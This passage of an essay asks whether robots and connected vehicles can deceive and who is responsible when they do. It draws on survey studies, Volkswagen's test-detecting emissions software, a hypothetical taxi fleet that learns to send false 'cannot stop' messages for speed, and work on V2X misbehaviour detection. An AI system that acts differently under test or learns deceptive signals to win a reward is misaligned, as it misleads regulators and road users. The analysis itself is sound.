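In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has asked whether anyone would have an objective basis for telling people they were wrong if more of them came to describe what machines produce as works of art. Likewise, if most drivers one day say that cars deceive them, a philosopher who objects may only be using the word in an older sense.

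Fossa notes that Turing, earlier in the same paper, had called it absurd to use a Gallup poll to settle whether machines can think. He also argues that anyone who treats usage as decisive may mistake the experience of some users for everyone's. If a family regards its robot as a friend, it should still be possible to ask whether that is reasonable. His best argument is that people already give reasons for and against using such words, which would make little sense if usage were the only standard. An opponent could answer that these disputes are just part of how usage changes.

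Coeckelbergh's question seems to conflate two kinds of change. "Computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living, and now it means a machine. The word took on a new meaning, so nobody made a mistake. But people who called whales fish and thought they breathed water were wrong, no matter how many people believed it.

If "deceive" changes its meaning as "computer" did, a future driver who says that a car deceived her may be right, but she will not be contradicting Fossa and colleagues. People will still be able to ask, using other words, whether the car aimed to give her a false belief. If speakers keep the old meaning and apply it to cars that have no such aim, they will be wrong even if they all agree. It therefore matters what people mean when they say that a machine lied.

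### The receptionist who lied

Kneer (2021) put the question in his title, *Can a Robot Lie?*, to ordinary speakers. He recruited 399 people in the United States online and kept 333 after checks on attention, comprehension and native language. Each read a short story about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Ken knows that the manager, Mary, does her paperwork on Monday afternoons and does not want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken thinks she is in her office but replies that she is "currently not in the hotel".

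For some participants Ken was an experienced employee, and for others he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence" that could make its own decisions. The story also had two endings. In one, Mary was in her office, so Ken's statement was false. In the other, she had just gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true.

The table shows how many participants said that Ken lied and how many said that he intended to deceive the guest. The percentages for intention are calculated from the coefficients of Kneer's regression.

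| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Ken intended to deceive | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |

Participants judged the robot and the human almost identically when the statement was false. Their judgments of the two differed significantly only on intention, when the statement happened to be true. Nearly everyone said that Ken had actually deceived the guest if the statement was false, but fewer than 20% said so if it was true. Participants blamed the robot as much as the human.

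They might have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a printer hates them. Stuart and Kneer (2021) tested for this in *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who spreads a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was a farm employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. Participants rated how wrong his action was, and their ratings depended mainly on whether he knew and hardly at all on which kind of agent he was. They then rated several descriptions of his state of mind, including that he knew, that he "knew" in inverted commas, and that he had information. Kneer reports that most people did not treat the robot's knowledge as merely metaphorical.

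This is good evidence that the ordinary concept of lying does not exclude machines. It is weaker evidence that people think real machines lie, because Kneer told participants what the robot in the story knew and thought. Most readers of Aesop would agree that the fox deceives the crow to get its cheese, but few believe that real foxes use flattery. Participants did have to infer the intention to deceive for themselves, but they could infer little else about a receptionist who says the opposite of what he thinks.

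Kneer also mentions findings which suggest that people are less willing to attribute mental states to machines when the question changes. In tests by Banks, people interpreted a robot's behaviour much as they would a human's but would not say outright that it had a mind. In a study by Kneer and Mikalonytė, participants who accepted a machine's painting as art still denied that the machine had wanted to make a painting or believed that it was making one. Kneer called for replications of the hotel experiment with other scenarios and with physical robots.

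### Lies, pretended feelings and hidden cameras

The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three types of robot deception. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. *The Parasitic Nature of Social AI* gives the example of a robot that reports an earthquake in Australia when there was none. A car could do this by telling its passenger that a clear road is closed. In superficial state deception, the robot seems to have a capacity or inner state that it lacks. A car could do this by turning painted "eyes" towards a pedestrian whom its sensors have missed. In hidden state deception, the robot conceals a capacity or inner state that it has. A car could do this by filming its passengers with a camera nobody has told them about.

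For *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero, Dula and colleagues gave each of 498 people one of three stories, each about a different type of robot deception. In the external story, a care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, that her husband will be home soon, although it knows that he died about three years ago. In the superficial story, a robot helping to carry a couch complains that it will be sore tomorrow, and a worried colleague tells it to stop. In the hidden story, a robot housekeeper in a rented holiday home films a guest without his knowledge. Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, rated their approval of it from −100 to 100, and described in their own words anyone else they thought had deceived someone.

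| Type of deception | Called the behaviour deceptive | Average approval | Named no deceiver besides the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| External (Maria's husband) | 55% | 23 | 79% |
| Superficial (the sore robot) | 55% | −39 | 75% |
| Hidden (the filming housekeeper) | 73% | −75 | 20% |

Participants approved of behaviour that they considered deceptive, at least when the lie spared a widow pain. But each of Danaher's types had only one story, and the stories differ in who benefits and who gets hurt, so the results may reflect those details more than the types. No story had a version with a human in the robot's place.

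In the hidden story, 111 of 161 participants named the owner or manager of the house as a deceiver, even though the story does not specify who arranged the filming. Only 16 named the programmer or creator. The paper's abstract attributes this deception to "designers", but most participants evidently had the owner or manager in mind. Participants mentioned programmers somewhat more often in the external story (36 of 169).

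It is also easier to agree that a robot's behaviour is "deceptive" than that the robot deceived someone, because appearances, or a bend in the road, can be deceptive without anyone intending it. "Deceitful", the word Nikitas and colleagues chose for vehicles, describes a character that deceives on purpose. Rosero and colleagues' participants did not have to call a robot deceitful, but some still resisted. When asked to justify what the sore robot did, 46 of 166 referred to its programming or said that a robot is unable to deceive. Kneer's yes-or-no questions did not let participants give that answer.

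The difference between the two adjectives could matter in traffic. Cecchini and colleagues showed ethicists and lay people everyday driving scenes that differed in the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. Character influenced moral judgements more consistently than the other two factors. The study did not test whether people judge automated vehicles in the same way. If they do, calling a vehicle deceitful may affect their judgement more than an exact account of what it transmitted.

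### Whom people blame on the road

In a 2019 review of trust research, Siegrist wrote that a washing machine or a car "certainly will not deceive people" because it lacks the intention. Hurst and Sintov (2022) quote this in *Trusting autonomous vehicles as moral agents improves related policy support* and challenge its underlying assumption that people do not credit technology with integrity. In four studies with 3,937 participants in the United States, they found that people who saw more integrity in automated vehicles were more willing to use them. Messages that raised the vehicles' perceived integrity also increased support for policies favouring the vehicles.

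Siegrist could still be right about cars even if Hurst and Sintov are right about people. Participants may also have taken the idea that a vehicle will "do the right thing" to mean only that it will brake in time. But someone who trusts a car to communicate openly may well call it deception if the car sends false messages.

According to Young (2022) in *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?*, a report for the British Psychological Society, the public blames the driver when an ordinary car hits a pedestrian and the manufacturer when the car is fully autonomous. If the car is partly automated, people put most of the blame on the driver, even in crashes that the researchers think drivers cannot reasonably avoid. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* describes an experiment in which a human and a machine shared control and both made a mistake.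 Respondents were more likely to blame the human, whether that person was the main driver or the backup. The institute suggests that the public does not yet see an automated vehicle as an agent that can decide freely.

People may blame a machine mainly when no person in the story seems a better candidate. Kneer did not ask his participants about the robot's maker, and Mary had not told Ken to lie. The crash studies, by contrast, involved drivers and manufacturers, and the holiday home case involved a landlord. This explanation is a guess, since the studies asked different questions and the crashes involved no deception. It would be easy to test by having Mary order the robot to turn guests away and then asking participants who deserves the blame. They might not put all of it on Mary, since Kneer reports that in other experiments he ran with Stuart, people judged humans who used robots as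 instruments too leniently.

### What a poll can settle

If "Only humans deceive in the ordinary sense" is a claim about how people speak, it is doubtful, because most of Kneer's participants who read about the robot said that it had lied and had meant to deceive. Most of the evidence comes from Americans, though, and attitudes to machines vary. LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), a news item from the university in Munich, reports that people treat machines more respectfully in Japan than in the West. The study it describes was about cooperation, so it doesn't indicate whether Japanese speakers would call a robot a liar more or less often.

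The sentence could also be a claim about machines, namely that none has the intentions deception requires. A survey cannot confirm or refute this. Kneer's participants did not contradict it, because they were judging a robot whose thoughts were stipulated in the story. They used much the same criteria as the philosophers, including a distinction between lying and deceiving someone. Someone could accept all their answers and still hold that no car on the market deceives anybody.

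Fossa and colleagues are best understood as proposing that people reserve "deceive", in its moral sense, for humans and use it of vehicles only by analogy. A poll showing that people use the word differently cannot refute this proposal, just as biologists did not have to stop classifying whales as mammals because sailors called them fish. But the biologists had reasons for their classification, and a rule about "deceive" needs reasons too. One possible reason is that it would keep attention on the person who altered the car. Surveys can show how much effort the rule would take, since writers who follow it will have to keep explaining themselves if people readily say that robots lie. Stuart and Kneer add that blaming machines could acquire moral and legal significance if it became widespread, even if it were a philosophical mistake.

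The most useful survey about vehicles would describe Chen and colleagues' junction without words such as "knows" and "thinks", then have respondents say who, if anyone, deceived whom. If most named the woman who altered the car, people could follow Fossa and colleagues' rule with very little change to how they speak of such attacks. The planner at the kerb would be a harder test, because nobody in that story decided to mislead the pedestrian.

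## The people behind the vehicle, and cases where no one intended the deception

Fossa and colleagues locate a deceitful vehicle's duplicity in "the intent embodied in the deceitful CAVs", which they identify as the intent of the human attackers who deploy it. They write that both the attacking car and the car it attacks only function as they are supposed to. Similarly, a grocer who tampers with his scale so that it reads 50 grams too heavy cheats all his customers, including the ones his assistant serves while he is out.

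Embodied intent is the purpose of the people who built or deployed a machine, as the machine's behaviour carries it out. If the grocer's rigged scale had instead drifted with age, it would overcharge by the same amount without embodying any plan to cheat. Weighing apples would not reveal the difference, so an investigator would have to find out what the grocer wanted and knew. For a vehicle, that may mean asking dozens of people.

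### An attacker and an owner

In Fossa and colleagues' overtaking simulation, the attacking car only followed a formula, but whoever deployed it would mean to trap the other car in the oncoming lane. The trap works whatever the other car's passengers believe, so the attacker could intend to endanger them without intending to deceive them. An attacker who feared that a passenger might press an emergency stop button would have a reason to make the attacking car look harmless, and the car would then carry out the attacker's intent to deceive as well as to harm.

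The person who wrote the formula need not share either intent. Fossa and colleagues put their simulation code online, and if a criminal adapted it for a real car, the car would serve the criminal's purpose. The researchers wanted to show that such an attack is feasible so that others could work on preventing it.

A car's owner and the company that wrote one of its settings can share the intent to deceive. Suppose a car has a "priority arrival" setting. When the owner switches it on, the car reports to the city's control centre that it will stay on the ring road, then takes a short cut through streets where the centre limits traffic. Nikitas and colleagues' definition covers this, because the car falsifies information about its path. An owner who has read the manual knows that the report is false and means the centre to rely on it. The company also knew that the report would be false and meant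 somebody to use the setting, though it had no particular journey in mind. If staff at the centre follow the traffic on a map, the owner and the company may both intend to give them a false belief. If only software processes the report, the result is a data divergence, as at Chen and colleagues' junction.

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, describes a similar division between a car's owner and a manufacturer that keeps updating its software. The owner sets the goal, and the company determines how the car pursues it. Nyholm is writing about responsibility for crashes, but the distinction is also useful for deception. An owner who thinks that "priority arrival" merely picks quieter roads has chosen only the goal. The false report then carries out only the company's intent, and the company has also misled her about what she switched on.

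### Volkswagen's emissions tests

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars misled people on a large scale, although the cars were neither connected nor automated. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency sent the company in September 2015, the software recognised official emissions tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The car ran its emission controls in full during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where it emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

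In the statement of facts for its 2017 guilty plea in the United States, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had realised around 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the coming American emissions limits and attract enough buyers. They wrote the test-recognition software instead. When parts began to fail in 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They then made the software better at recognising a test, partly by using the angle of the steering wheel.

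That repair is strong evidence of intent, because the engineers improved the one function that made the deception work. They and their supervisors meant regulators to believe that the cars met the limits, and the regulators did, as did hundreds of thousands of American buyers. The owners put these cars on the road but were among the people deceived, so the intent behind the deception was the makers'.

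The laboratory's instruments measured the exhaust correctly. Regulators wrongly inferred from the test what the car would emit in ordinary driving, and the software was there to make that inference fail. Code that recognises a test bench can also have an innocent purpose, since a stability system might otherwise mistake two turning wheels and two still ones for a skid. A programmer could have written that part without knowing about the plan to deceive regulators. Embodied intent therefore belongs to the whole arrangement, and an investigator who examined only one component might not find it.

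### Deception about a vehicle

People can also mislead others about a vehicle whose own signals are accurate. *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), a press release from the California Department of Motor Vehicles, summarises a dispute of this kind over the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features. From May 2021, Tesla marketed them as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the department, the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles then and still cannot.

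An administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. In December the department adopted the judge's findings but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". On 17 February 2026 the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

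Tesla has sued to overturn the ruling, arguing that it unfairly portrays the company as a fraud, according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*. No outcome appears to have been reported by early October 2026. Buyers have brought a separate class action. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that a federal appeals court ended its class status because nothing proved that all the buyers had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The buyers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

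Tesla's intentions are harder to determine. The headline of the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) uses the word "deceptive", but the judge concluded that the name "Autopilot" is misleading. California's Vehicle Code forbids manufacturers and dealers to publish statements that they know, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. A company can break that rule without wanting anyone to believe a falsehood. Tesla did know that drivers had to pay attention. Nyholm recounts that after a fatal crash in 2016, it insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Jacobs reports in *California threatens to halt Tesla sales over Autopilot marketing* that Tesla defended itself by pointing to its repeated warnings to drivers and arguing that the department had taken isolated statements out of context.

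Whatever Tesla intended, the driving system had no part in the deception. It steered and braked the car, while the misleading statements were on a website. An hour of smooth motorway driving might have made a buyer trust the car more, but the car would have driven the same way with a more modest name.

Cruise, a company that operated driverless taxis, gave US regulators a false account of a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration the next day left out the dragging, although employees had already seen it on video. Cruise admitted in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation.

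The taxi also made a serious error. Engineers hired by Cruise's lawyers found that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, which explains why it tried to pull over. Nobody caused this error on purpose, and the taxi's cameras recorded what happened. The false account came from people who left something out of a document. Embodied intent does not apply here, because the taxi's behaviour did not carry out anyone's plan to mislead the regulators.

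### A fleet that learned to send false messages

A deception can also arise from a vehicle's behaviour without anyone planning it. Suppose that the fleet operator whose tuning program spread false "cannot stop" messages runs taxis. The engineers wrote the program to shorten journeys, and at first nobody at the company knows about the false messages. Other vehicles wait at junctions because of them, and a passenger in a waiting vehicle may believe that the taxi could not stop.

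Suppose an analyst notices after three months that the taxis send the message twice as often as identical cars elsewhere. If the taxis' brakes are no worse, about half the messages are false. She tells her manager, who likes the journey times and leaves the program running. From then on, he is knowingly continuing a deception he could end.

English courts treated similar conduct as deception under the old law. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ray*, a man finished a restaurant meal, decided not to pay, and sat quietly at the table until he had a chance to leave. By staying there, he continued to represent himself as a customer who would pay. The manager's silence is like the diner's, but his taxis also give out new false information at every junction.

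During the first three months, it seems that nobody deceived anyone in the ordinary sense. No one at the company intended to create a false belief, and the tuning program, unlike the planner at the kerb, contains no estimate of what others expect. The false messages are functional deception, because they persist as a result of the advantage they bring. This does not clear the company of blame, since it may have built the system badly without intending to deceive anyone.

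### Reckless engineers and ignorant companies

Some of the engineers might count as deceivers under English law's former, wider definition of deception. Section 15(4) of the Theft Act 1968 covered any deception by words or conduct, "whether deliberate or reckless". Recklessness depended mainly on the defendant's state of mind, so he had to be aware that what he represented might be untrue. The Fraud Act kept part of this idea by also covering people who know only that a statement might be untrue.

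Everyday usage seems to allow for reckless deception too. If an estate agent tells a buyer that the roof is sound without looking at it, and the roof leaks, most people would probably say that he deceived her, even if he hoped it was true. An engineer at the taxi company would be in a similar position if he suspected that tuning the program for speed would produce false messages and released it without checking. An engineer who never thought of the risk would not be reckless under the 1968 Act, however obvious it should have been. The old offence would not have covered the taxis' messages anyway, because it concerned property.

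Perhaps the company intended a deception that none of its employees intended. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit, hold that an organisation can have aims and judgements of its own if it has established procedures for forming them. Volkswagen fits this view fairly well, because supervisors and engineers worked on the software for years and the plan did not belong to any one of them.

Suppose that in the taxi company the traffic team knows that "cannot stop" messages win priority, the data team knows that the messages have doubled, and the workshop knows that the brakes are fine. Nobody has put the three facts together. One could say that the company knows its messages are false, since its offices hold all the facts between them. But it is hard to see how the company could intend them to be false. It would have made the same decisions if the workshop had found the brakes faulty, because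 nobody making the decisions had the workshop's information.

Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, discusses a ferry disaster that raises the same difficulty. The official inquiry found that the ferry company was extremely sloppy, with poor checking and management routines, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to penalise. Another philosopher, Moen, objects that the case is atypical because the standard examples involve groups with a clear structure. The case still shows how a company's carelessness can exceed any one employee's share of it, although even the combined carelessness of many people does not amount to an intention to mislead.

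### Nyholm on responsibility gaps

If no engineer was reckless and the company did not intend to deceive anyone, there may be a harm for which somebody should be held responsible but nobody can be. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, the term originally expressed a concern that "learning automata" would make it harder or impossible to blame people when something goes wrong.

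Nyholm begins with Robert Sparrow's argument that programmers cannot fully predict or control what an autonomous weapon does, and that the commanding officer's orders do not fully determine it. Sparrow also argues that holding the weapon itself responsible makes no sense, because it cannot suffer from punishment. Nyholm replies that unpredictability alone does not excuse anyone. Someone who chooses to use equipment she knows is dangerous can be responsible for the harm it causes, even if a randomising algorithm controls it and she could not predict that harm. He thinks a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine itself had a significant form of autonomy.

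He then considers how independent an automated car is. He accepts that it has a fairly advanced form of agency, since it pursues goals in response to its surroundings while following traffic rules. But people set its goals, supervise it, and can stop it or change its software. It also cannot discuss the reasons for its actions or defend them against criticism, as a responsible agent could.

Nyholm compares the car to a small child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches. The child does most of the work, but the two act together under the parent's direction. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun. Nyholm sees automated driving as a similarly unequal collaboration, in which the humans are responsible for what the machine does.

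To find the responsible people, Nyholm asks who supervises the car, who can start or stop it, whose preferences its driving style follows, who is best placed to observe it on the road, and who broadly understands how it works. For the taxis, the answer to nearly all of these questions is the operator, since the passenger only names a destination. So on his account, the operator is responsible even in the first three months. He accepts that a real gap in responsibility could arise if people lost control of a machine and could neither stop nor update it.

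But the taxi operator is unlike the bank robber, who planned the robbery. A closer comparison is a father who sends his daughter to collect money for a school trip and praises her for collecting it quickly, then discovers that she has been telling the neighbours the money is for an orphanage. He has to answer for what she said, but he did not lie to anyone. Similarly, the person whom Nyholm's questions identify as answerable for the false messages need not have deceived anyone.

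### Replies to Nyholm

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, accepts that people supervise these machines but denies that they collaborate with them. He suggests that people are responsible for such a machine as they are for an instrument they use. This seems more natural than the collaboration view for a taxi's tuning program, which can hardly share a plan with anyone. The practical result is much the same, since a grocer is responsible for his scale without collaborating with it.

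de Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, raises a more serious problem. She argues that worries about gaps remain justified when several people are involved and have no obvious shared collaboration. Suppose one firm wrote the taxis' tuning program, another built the brake monitor, and the city decided that vehicles reporting brake trouble should have priority. Each made a reasonable choice for its own purposes, and the false messages needed all three. Nyholm admits that such cases are very difficult and does not try to settle them. Still, not knowing how to divide responsibility among three parties is different from having nobody to hold responsible.

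In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, an expert group's report for the European Commission, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) take seriously the possibility of a gap in culpability. In their example, a developer could not reasonably have foreseen how a vehicle would behave, and its user lacked the skill to control it. They recommend that companies organize their work so that at least one person always has enough power and knowledge to answer for the system. They also warn against scapegoating, such as blaming an individual developer for her employer's choice. The engineer who wrote the taxis' tuning program could easily be blamed in this way if the managers had decided to reward only speed.

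*The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) denies that responsibility gaps exist. On this view, a harm caused by a machine may be blameless, like some accidents with ordinary cars. Otherwise, people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. The disagreement with Bonnefon and colleagues is partly verbal, because when a developer could not have foreseen a harm, one side might call the case a responsibility gap and the other might call the harm blameless. But it matters whether the people harmed can reasonably expect someone to be at fault. Someone who arrives late because of a false brake warning may feel cheated, but she would have nobody to resent if no one was to blame.

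*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split into two, one concerned with knowledge and the other with control. By this distinction, the taxi company lacked only knowledge, because it could have switched off the tuning program on any day of those three months but did not know it had a reason to.

### Intention or negligence

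Embodied intent does not explain the taxis' false messages. The taxis carry out their makers' wish for short journeys, but nobody wanted them to mislead. If the makers intended whatever the taxis did to fulfil that wish, then the father would also have intended his daughter's story about the orphanage.

Fossa and colleagues could answer that they were writing about vehicles that people deploy as weapons, and their claim holds for those. It also holds for the deceptive setting and for Volkswagen, if we look for intent among makers as well as users. But they also say, more generally, that the moral, social and legal consequences of a data divergence "belong to the sphere of human deception". That is too narrow to cover the taxis, because if anyone was at fault in the first three months, it was probably for carelessness rather than deception.

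Negligence means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken, whether or not one thought of the risk. A grocer who has not tested his scale for ten years has not lied, but his customers can still blame him for overcharging them. The taxi operator could have compared a sample of "cannot stop" messages with the brake records with little effort. It also had some warning, since researchers have already reported robots that developed deceptive signals, and Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a vehicle can gain at a junction by sending false data. An operator that now rewards its vehicles only for speed, and lets the same program adjust their safety messages, has less excuse for false messages than a company that had this problem before anyone had described it.

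Negligence therefore needs to be a separate ground of responsibility alongside embodied intent. Widening "intent" to include carelessness would put the taxi operator in the same class as Volkswagen's engineers, who wanted regulators to believe something false. Carelessness could also be grounds for blaming the makers of the planner at the kerb, whatever the planner itself intended.

An operator might check every message against the brake records and have outsiders test the fleet, and the taxis might still learn another misleading behavior, such as slowing down in a way that makes other vehicles expect them to turn. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen this, nobody is to blame for it. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish gaps in culpability from gaps in accountability and in active responsibility, and this case involves only a gap in culpability. The operator can still explain what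 its taxis did and stop them from doing it again. It could also compensate anyone they had harmed, since, as Bonnefon and colleagues point out, liability schemes can work without finding anyone at fault.

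## Whether confusing the meanings leads to poor countermeasures

Compensating people harmed by a false message does not prevent the next one. Fossa and colleagues end their chapter with advice on prevention. They say engineers should reduce the mismatch between a driving system's data and the facts, while the moral problem should be addressed by looking at the people who deceive and the people who are deceived, not at the driving systems. They warn that mixing the two senses of "deceive" will lead to "ineffective responses".

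They give this warning in a single sentence. Spelled out, the argument behind it seems to be:

1. Words such as "deceive" have a technical sense and a moral sense, and the two differ.
2. People who mix the senses look for the problem in the wrong place.
3. People who look for a problem in the wrong place respond to it ineffectively.
4. Therefore, mixing the senses leads to ineffective responses.

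The first premise holds, since a data divergence in a roadside computer is not the same as a false belief in a driver. The second is a claim about how people behave, so it needs evidence. The third is almost self-evident, although people sometimes fix a problem they have misunderstood.

### Patching the software or fining the owner

Suppose the road authority at Chen and colleagues' junction hears that a car deceived its traffic signal and treats this only as a defect in the signal. It rewrites the scheduling software so that one late car no longer determines the plan, then closes the case. The change helps, but the woman who altered her car still has the car and can look for another weakness.

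An authority could also make the opposite mistake and punish someone for a technical fault. Suppose a car's faulty satellite receiver places the car 40 metres from where it really is. An official sees "deceitful vehicle" in a log and fines the owner, but the fine doesn't fix the receiver.

An authority could make either mistake without confusing the meanings. It might only patch its software because it cannot find the attacker, or fine the owner because the law holds owners liable for defects. Blaming the wording would require evidence that the official would have acted differently if the log had used the phrase "false position data". Fossa and colleagues cite no such case, and there seems to be no well-known one.

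Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication*, give two reasons why countermeasures can be "ineffective or misguided", and neither involves the meaning of mental words such as "deceive". The first is that the weaknesses that seem to matter depend on the kind of attacker the designers assumed. The second is that people who generalise about attacks on all CAVs tend to neglect the security perimeter, the boundary that a design has to defend.

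The closest thing to a documented case concerns marketing. Solicitors Journal's *New regulations protect terms for vehicles* reports a concern that misleading advertising can make drivers think they don't need to watch the road. But a name such as "Autopilot" exaggerates what a car can do without confusing anyone about who is deceiving whom.

Nikitas and colleagues freely use words such as "deliberately" and "ulterior motive", so if the second premise were right, they should have looked for remedies in the wrong place. But *The Deceitful Connected and Autonomous Vehicle* recommends both technical measures and measures for people. The technical ones include adversarial training (training software on examples of attacks) and weighted voting, in which a system combines several reports and gives some more weight than others. For people, it recommends education, training, licensing and legislation,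 so that users and controllers can prevent, control or report deceitful activities. Fossa and colleagues propose much the same division of work.

Fossa and colleagues could reply that experts know what they mean, but their readers may misunderstand. They could also point out that the summary's measures for people do not mention manufacturers, even though a company that sold a "priority arrival" setting would be an obvious target for legislation. Talk of deceitful vehicles may have made the people who build them easier to overlook, but the omission could have other causes, since a short summary leaves out many things.

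### What a certificate proves

When a car joins a certificate scheme, an authority checks that it is a genuine device and issues a certificate linking it to a public key, a number that anyone may know. The car keeps a matching private key secret and uses it to compute a signature for each message, which receivers check with the public key. If someone has altered the message, or if the sender has no valid certificate, the check fails and the receiver discards the message.

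This stops an outsider with a radio from posing as an enrolled car. It can also stop a private car from posing as an ambulance, if the certificate records the type of vehicle. But it does not stop an enrolled car from sending false data, as happens at Chen and colleagues' junction. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* that such a car can also invent an emergency or reuse old information.

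The 2020 paper that introduced the dataset *VeReMi Extension* concludes that certified vehicles need a second safeguard, misbehaviour detection. This checks whether the content of a message is plausible, regardless of who sent it or why.

### Checking whether a message is plausible

If a car reports a speed of 50 km/h, its reported position should move about 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second. If it moves 20 metres, which would take a speed of 720 km/h, at least one of the figures is wrong. The receiver can also check whether the position is on a road, whether it is within radio range, and whether its own camera detects a car there. The camera check would be useful at Chen and colleagues' junction, where an attacker could invent a track that obeyed the laws of motion but could not put a car in front of a roadside camera.

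A broken receiver and a hacked one can fail these checks in the same way. The data that researchers use to test detectors reflect this. *VeReMi NextGen* (Hermann, Remmers and colleagues, 2026) simulates traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt and adds 15 types of attack, including feigned braking. Each message has an "attacker" field, which is 1 if at least one value deviates significantly from the truth, and 0 if the message is legitimate or the deviation is too small to matter. A message from a designated attacker can therefore get a 0. Despite its name, the field records an error in the data rather than blame for the sender, and this does not make a detector trained on it work any worse.

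*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) describes a detector that reads a short series of Basic Safety Messages and its own recent decisions, then classifies the behaviour as genuine or false. In training, the detector gained points for correct decisions and lost points for mistakes, with a larger penalty for missing false data than for raising a false alarm.

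They tested the detector on data from *VeReMi Extension*, first with complete messages and then with some values missing, as happens when a lorry blocks the signal. The table shows the share of wrong decisions, calculated from their reported accuracy, and the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of false data the detector caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The last two columns show the results with 20% of the values missing at random.

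| Type of false data | Wrong decisions, complete data | F1, complete data | Wrong decisions, 20% missing | F1, 20% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same position repeated | 1% | 0.98 | 18% | 0.58 |
| Position shifted by a fixed amount | 1% | 0.98 | 11% | 0.81 |
| Random positions | 2% | 0.97 | 8% | 0.86 |
| Random speeds | 0% | 1.00 | 11% | 0.77 |
| Correct values sent late | 9% | 0.82 | 11% | 0.78 |

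With complete data, the detector outperformed XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, on every type. XGBoost got 20% of its decisions wrong on late messages. However, attackers who hid false data in the gaps often escaped the detector. These results may also overstate how well detectors work, since Hermann and colleagues found the attacks in their newer dataset harder to detect.

Sedar and Kalalas do not report false alarms and missed attacks separately. For late messages, their two measures together imply about 20 correct detections and 9 mistakes in every 100 decisions, but the mistakes could be either kind. The difference matters a great deal to an honest owner, because a false alarm treats honest messages as an attack.

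Wrongly flagging honest vehicles matters more when attackers are rare. In Hermann and colleagues' simulation, 20% of vehicles are attackers. At that rate, a detector that flags 99% of attackers and 1% of honest vehicles would flag 19,800 attackers and 800 honest vehicles out of 100,000, so 96% of the flagged vehicles would be attackers. If only 100 of the 100,000 vehicles were attackers, it would flag 99 attackers and 999 honest vehicles, so 91% of the flagged vehicles would be honest.

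Such a detector may still be useful if a flag only makes other cars ignore a vehicle's messages for a few minutes, but it would be a very poor basis for fines. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, describe one purpose of misbehaviour detection as revocation, meaning that other vehicles stop accepting the offender's messages. Revocation is a sensible precaution against a hacked or broken car, but the owner of a broken car should be able to repair it and rejoin without anyone treating her as a cheat. Fossa and colleagues' warning has some merit here, because an official could easily mistake "misbehaviour detected" for a finding of guilt.

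Wehmer and Baumgart (2021) argue in *A Practical Evaluation Method for Misbehavior Detection* that counting wrongly classified messages is also a poor measure of danger on the road. One false message that makes a car brake hard on a motorway matters more than a thousand that no vehicle acts on. Gaber and colleagues built a simulation that tracks how false messages affect the movement of the cars that receive them. It had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 could change speed in response to messages. The 76 attacks fell into nine groups, and every group changed the speeds that the software requested. While these requests were active, the researchers switched off a check that normally keeps simulated cars at a safe following speed, so any collisions are poor evidence of what would happen on a real road.

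In one sequence, a car reacted to a false message and then accurately reported its new movement, and that report influenced another vehicle. The report would have passed a plausibility check.

### When every message is true

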